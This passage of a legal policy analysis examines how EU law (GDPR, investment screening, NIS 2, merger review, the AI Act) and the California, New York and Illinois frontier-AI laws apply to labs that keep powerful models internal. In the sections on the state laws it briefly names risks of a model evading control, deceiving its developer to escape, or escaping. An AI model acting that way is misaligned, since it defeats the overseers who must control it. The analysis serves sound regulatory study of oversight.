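Having no European office also has a disadvantage. According to heise online, a company with a main establishment in the Union deals mostly with one lead regulator, but each national authority can separately fine a company with no such establishment, such as Clearview, on behalf of the people in its own country. The maximum for the most serious breaches is €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In theory, the 27 Member States could fine a laboratory with no revenue a total of €540 million. Courts would expect the total to be proportionate, and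 the company could leave the fines unpaid as long as it kept its people and money out of Europe.

### What a regulator could demand from the Paris office

If the company had an office in Paris, it would find the French regulator harder to ignore. Article 58 of the GDPR lets a data-protection authority order a company to provide any information the authority needs for its tasks and to give access to its premises and computers. The company would probably also have had to assess the risks to people's rights before training, and the regulator could request that assessment. These rules would apply even though the company had never placed the model on the market.

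These powers could give officials a detailed account of where the training data came from, how the company secures the model and who can use it. Officials could also test the model. In a December 2024 opinion on AI models, the European Data Protection Board said that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because people may be able to extract some of that data from it. A regulator could check for this by prompting the model for information about named people, but it would have no comparable reason to test whether the model could help someone shut down a power grid.

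The same opinion says that a regulator may order a company to delete a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if deletion is proportionate. Few other powers in EU law could stop an unreleased model so completely. But the regulator would first have to consider milder measures, such as deleting part of the dataset. The model's danger to the public would not by itself justify deletion, so a company could keep a very dangerous model trained on lawfully processed data.

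### Foreign investment in a European laboratory

The Union's new law on foreign investment is more closely tied to a model's capabilities. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1386* (2026) requires every Member State to require prior approval for certain investments, including those in a company established there that "conducts research in or develops" technology used for systemic-risk models. The provision also lists production for chips, but only research and development for AI, so a laboratory can be covered without selling anything.

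Suppose an American chip maker wants a fifth of the shares and two board seats in a Paris laboratory that has trained a systemic-risk model and kept it private. From 17 January 2028, the investor will need French approval beforehand if the deal gives it effective participation in the laboratory's management or control, which a purely financial stake does not. Existing national rules apply until then, and every Member State already has a screening mechanism, the last of which Cyprus set up in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *The New EU FDI Screening Regulation*. The French rules already list artificial intelligence research as a sensitive activity.

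The laboratory should not be able to rely on the AI Act's exclusion for models used in research before release, even though the new law borrows the Act's definitions. Applying the exclusion would remove most of the meaning from the words "conducts research in or develops". The law also covers know-how, which a laboratory has long before it has a finished model.

The French authority would have 45 days for an initial review and could then open a longer investigation. It could ask the investor, or anyone in the chain of control above the investor or the laboratory, about ownership, funding and the laboratory's activities. They would normally have 15 days to answer. If the authority found a likely threat to security or public order, it could attach conditions to the deal, such as cybersecurity measures or limits on the investor's access to sensitive technology. It could prohibit or unwind the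 investment only if no milder measure would work. The Member State makes the decision, although the Commission can give an opinion.

The security concern here is the investor's influence. Under the law, authorities are to consider whether an investor is likely to help a third country's military, so an official might ask about the model's capabilities to judge what a foreign government could gain. If the investor is harmless, the authority has to approve the deal, however dangerous the model is.

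The Californian company would mostly avoid this law. The Union does not require advance approval for a "greenfield" investment, such as opening a new office in Paris, though a Member State may. Buying a French laboratory that works on systemic-risk models would require approval, and French officials could then question the Californian company as the investor. The law does not cover money that American investors put into the company at home.

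### Computing capacity in the Union

The five-month training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP would need nearly 10,000 chips at the speed assumed earlier. If each used 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, the run would draw about 14 megawatts. Operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment already report their energy use to the Union each year. The operator of a Finnish data centre of this size would therefore file a report, but it would not show what the centre's customers had trained.

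Cybersecurity law could give authorities a little more information. The Union's NIS 2 directive requires most commercial data-centre and cloud operators to warn the national authority within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and to send a fuller notification within 72 hours. A break-in that exposed a customer's model could count as such an incident. But the operator might not know what the stolen files contained, and the directive generally does not treat a laboratory that runs a data centre only for its own use as a data-centre provider.

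The Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Outline on the proposal for the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)* (2026). The proposal, which is not yet law, concerns Europe's computing supply and its independence from foreign companies. The European Parliament's summary lists faster permits for data centres in special zones, assessments by Member States of their dependence on foreign suppliers, and common rules for public purchasing. The law firm Arthur Cox expects the potential for reusing waste heat to influence where developers can build in those zones. Permit officials could therefore ask a developer what it will do with the heat from its chips, but the published outlines mention no duty to disclose what the chips are training.

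### Mergers and partnerships

The Commission reviews a merger when one company gains lasting control of another and their turnover is high enough. Under the main test, the companies' combined worldwide turnover must exceed €5 billion, and at least two of them must each have turnover of more than €250 million in the Union. An alternative test requires at least two of them to have more than €100 million each in the Union. A target laboratory with no sales meets neither test's turnover requirement, even if its purchase price is $30 billion.

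Some national laws have other triggers. Germany can review a purchase worth more than €400 million if the target has substantial operations there. When Microsoft hired most of the staff of the American AI company Inflection in 2024, the German authority decided that the hiring amounted to a merger, but that it could not review the deal because Inflection had too little business in Germany. The authority probably could not review a purchase of Safe Superintelligence either, because the company has no known European presence.

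Italy can ask for notification of some deals below its usual thresholds. It did so in 2024 when Nvidia bought Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software manages AI chips. Italy then referred the deal to the Commission, which approved it. Such referrals have been harder since *Illumina* (2024), in which the Court of Justice held that a Member State cannot refer a merger it has no power to review itself. The national authority would need to find a risk to competition in its own market.

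A partnership without a change of control can still break the ban on anticompetitive agreements if it affects competition in the Union. The Commission could then question the laboratory under competition law, whether or not it is a provider under the AI Act. In a merger case or a case about an anticompetitive agreement, officials could demand internal emails, product plans and test results, which might reveal that an unreleased model was far ahead of its rivals. They would treat that lead as a competition problem, so they could block a merger or require changes to a deal, but they could not require safety tests simply because the model was dangerous.

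### Which lever would reveal most

Officials could learn the most about a dangerous model through investment screening, because they have a reason to ask about its capabilities and can withhold approval until they get an answer. Data-protection law applies to more laboratories and allows a harsher remedy, but regulators enforcing it ask about personal data. The ranking below assumes that each law applies.

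| Rank | Lever | What officials could learn | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investment screening | The model's strategic and military value, its security, who could gain access | Prohibit or unwind the investment |
| 2 | Data protection | Training data, security, what the model reveals about individuals | Order deletion of the model |
| 3 | Merger and partnership review | Internal plans and test results that bear on competition | Block the merger or end the agreement |
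| 4 | Rules for data centres | Energy use and some security breaches | Orders and fines against the operator |

An official who discovers a dangerous model while screening an investment might be unable to alert the AI Office. Article 17 of the new investment law lets officials use information only for the purpose for which they received it, unless whoever supplied it explicitly agrees to another use. EU merger law has a similar restriction. The Commission could therefore receive a file on a Paris laboratory's unreleased model during an investment review and not be free to use it to designate that model under the AI Act.

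## Laws that name internal use, and proposals to extend the AI Act

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that expressly cover a developer's internal use of its most powerful AI models, which the AI Act does not clearly do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's law, Senate Bill 53, in September 2025, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), and it took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois later modelled their laws on it. The main duties in all three laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a laboratory that sells nothing is exempt from most of those duties.

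### California's SB 53

Under SB 53, a "frontier developer" is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". The definition, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not mention customers or a market. A company meets this definition when it starts a training run that it intends to exceed 10^26 operations, and later fine-tuning counts towards the total.

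That threshold is ten times the AI Act's. The Californian company's model, trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, would be a systemic-risk model under the AI Act but not a frontier model under California's law. At the rough prices used earlier, training a successor with 2 × 10^26 FLOP would cost the company about $280 million to $420 million, which a laboratory with several billion dollars can afford.

The heavier duties apply to "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. They must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must explain how the company secures unreleased models and how it reviews the risks before using a model "extensively internally". It must also cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.

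SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of these internal risks every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. The Office keeps the summaries confidential. SB 53 does not let the Office test the model or order the developer to stop using it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. California therefore learns about internal use that the EU's AI Office may never hear of, but the AI Office has much stronger powers over models within its authority.

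SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten more than 50 people with death or serious injury, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a model that evades control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. An engineer's concern that a model could help an amateur shut down a power grid falls outside this definition, because the amateur would still be directing the attack. The concern would more likely qualify if the model could carry out the attack alone.

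### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its original version counted developers as large if they had spent more than $100 million on computing power, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). That test would have covered the company's new training run. In 2026, the legislature replaced it with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. This change exempted laboratories without revenue from the heavier duties. The same amendment added a duty to send officials summaries of risks from internal use, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

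The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A company that rented a data centre in Buffalo for a training run would probably meet this condition, whereas renting one in Finland does not bring it under the EU AI Act. New York also lets its regulator consider additional reporting requirements, but that power does not include changing the definition of a large developer.

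Illinois signed SB 315 into law on 6 July 2026 and went further than the other two states by requiring annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The audits begin in 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The final law, *Public Act 104-0538* (Illinois General Assembly), repeats California's wording on extensive internal use. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) reports that large developers must send summaries of internal risks every three months or on another reasonable schedule, and that all frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

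Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. For a laboratory outside those states, this interpretation reintroduces something close to a market trigger, because users cannot access an unreleased model. Safe Superintelligence has an office in Palo Alto, which gives California a more direct link to it.

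### Billions in funding and no revenue

The table below assumes a laboratory that has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, has a sufficient link to all three states, has no revenue and releases nothing. Some of the Illinois details come from the version of the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| Duty | State | Does it apply to the laboratory? |
|---|---|---|
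| Publish and follow a risk framework that covers internal use | All three, from 2028 in Illinois | No |
| Send officials summaries of risks from internal use | All three | No |
| File a statement naming owners and contacts | New York and Illinois | No |
| Pay for an annual independent audit | Illinois, from 2028 | No |
| Publish a report on a model when deploying it | All three | Only if it deploys the model |
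| Report critical safety incidents | All three: 15 days in California, 72 hours elsewhere | Yes, but these laws set no fine for it |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | All three | Yes, but these laws set no fine for it |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | California and Illinois | Yes |

The duty to report incidents is narrower than it seems. A developer must report the theft of a model only if the theft leads to death, injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It must also report a model that deceives the developer to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This second requirement suits internal use well because it applies even if nobody has been hurt. But the civil penalties for failing to report apply only to large developers.

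California's protection for staff has more force because employees can sue and recover legal fees. It covers employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but the law does not list the AI Office in Brussels as a recipient.

A revenue threshold has the same weakness as a market trigger because both depend on customers. The AI Act's trigger is whether the developer has supplied the model to any customer in the Union, and SB 53's threshold measures the revenue of the company and its affiliates in the previous year. Money from investors is not revenue, and SB 53 does not specify whether interest on deposits is. Even if interest counts, a laboratory with no other revenue, earning 4 per cent, would need more than $12.5 billion on deposit to exceed $500 million.

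California's revenue test works better for companies that sell some models and withhold others. OpenAI's sales make it a large developer, so its duties in California extend to every frontier model it trains, including those it withholds. Under the AI Act, officials would first have to establish whether a withheld model counts as a version of one already on the market. California's test also counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so it covers a laboratory owned by a rich parent company. A minority investor such as Nvidia normally doesn't count as an affiliate.

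Lawmakers chose revenue to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and because a company can check last year's accounts before it starts training. But a laboratory that can spend $280 million on one training run can also afford to write a risk assessment. SB 53 allows for this problem by requiring California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition so that it covers "well-resourced" frontier developers. A test based on training costs or money raised would fit that description better than revenue, although outsiders would find it harder to check. The state legislature would still have to adopt any change.

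### Clarifying the Guidelines

The Commission could revise its Guidelines without a vote in the European Parliament. Apollo Research suggests adding examples of exempt scientific research, such as a model that simulates how a fruit fly walks. The Commission could also say whether a research agent counts as in use where its servers are or where its users are, and whether the exemption for purely internal processes can ever apply to a systemic-risk model.

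In 2026, the Commission did not explain how the Act applies to a laboratory that uses a model for years and never releases it, either on its April page about the Guidelines or in the later remarks by Virkkunen and the official who spoke to Euronews.

Revised Guidelines would need a definition of internal use, and Pistillo quotes two. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix and colleagues, 2025) limits it to systems available "exclusively for the developing organization". A 2025 report by Acharya and Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also allows the company to give a few outside experts access. Under this broader definition, a laboratory could invite independent testers without turning internal use into a release. SB 53 has a similar effect because its definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

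The main objection is that the Commission cannot extend a law by reinterpreting it, and a court might prefer the literal wording. The Commission could answer that companies already have to guess what the Act means, and that a court case would at least produce an authoritative ruling. That answer is good for vague phrases such as "in the Union", but weaker for Article 2(1)(a), which does not mention putting models into service.

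### Amending Article 2

The European Parliament and the Council could amend the Act to cover companies that put a general-purpose model into service in the Union. They would also have to change the definitions of "provider" and "putting into service" in Article 3. The AI Office would then no longer need to rely on Recital 97 to apply the Act to a laboratory whose staff in Paris use its unreleased model.

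Laboratories would object that this burdens research before anyone knows whether it will lead to a product. The EU Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific freedom, and the Act exempts models built solely for science. Supporters could keep that exemption and limit the new duties to systemic-risk models, which few universities can afford to train. Large developers already do some of this work. Pistillo notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have included thresholds for automated AI research in their safety policies.

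The objection that the amendment would mostly affect European laboratories is harder to answer. AMI Labs could not easily stop using its own models in Paris, whereas a Californian company could close ten accounts in an afternoon. A lighter amendment would let the AI Office question any "developer" with a presence in the Union, as competition officials can question any undertaking. It would not require the developer to evaluate its model, but officials would at least learn that the model existed.

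### How far an amendment could reach

If the AI Act copied California's trigger and started its duties at training, it would still need a territorial link to the developer. In *Air Transport Association of America* (2011), the Court of Justice let the Union charge airlines for emissions from an entire flight, including the part over the ocean, because the aircraft took off or landed in the Union. A laboratory that works only in California has no comparable link to the Union.

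Supporters of extending the Act could cite *Intel* (2017), in which the Court accepted that competition law can cover conduct abroad if it will foreseeably have immediate and substantial effects in the Union. A stolen or escaped model could have substantial effects, but a model still under its developer's control has had none and may never have any. Even if the Union claimed authority over the developer, it would have the same difficulty collecting fines as it has had with Clearview.

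### The limits of the internal-market power

Each EU law also needs a legal basis in the Union's treaties. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules to improve the internal market. In 2000, the Court annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because Article 114 does not give the Union a general power to regulate the market. A laboratory could argue that rules for a model nobody sells would do even less for trade than that directive did.

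The best reply comes from another tobacco case, *British American Tobacco* (2002). The Court upheld a ban on making high-tar cigarettes in the Union, even those meant for export, because smugglers could bring them back and undermine the rules for cigarettes on sale. Similarly, someone could steal an unreleased model and put it on the Union market. Lawmakers could add that separate French and German rules for AI laboratories would divide the market, but they would need to show that such rules were likely.

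The Union already regulates some laboratories that sell nothing. A 2009 directive requires those working with genetically modified micro-organisms to assess the risks and notify the authorities before they first use their premises for this work. But the directive rests on the Union's environmental powers, which are a poor legal basis for regulating language models. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union can allow the Union to act where the treaties don't give it the necessary powers, but only if every Member State agrees.

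### The scheduled reviews

As adopted in 2024, Article 112 of the AI Act requires the Commission to report by August 2028 on whether the AI Office has sufficient powers, and by August 2029 on the Act as a whole. Waiting for these reviews would let the Commission learn from the American laws. By August 2028, California should have published two annual reports on safety incidents and New York one, and the first Illinois audits may be finished.

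The scheduled reviews may come too late. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, five months before the first report is due. The Commission can propose an amendment at any time. Its most recent changes to the Act, proposed in November 2025, took effect the following July, but they mainly postponed or relaxed duties. The original Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law. At that pace, new duties proposed after the 2029 review would become law in late 2032.
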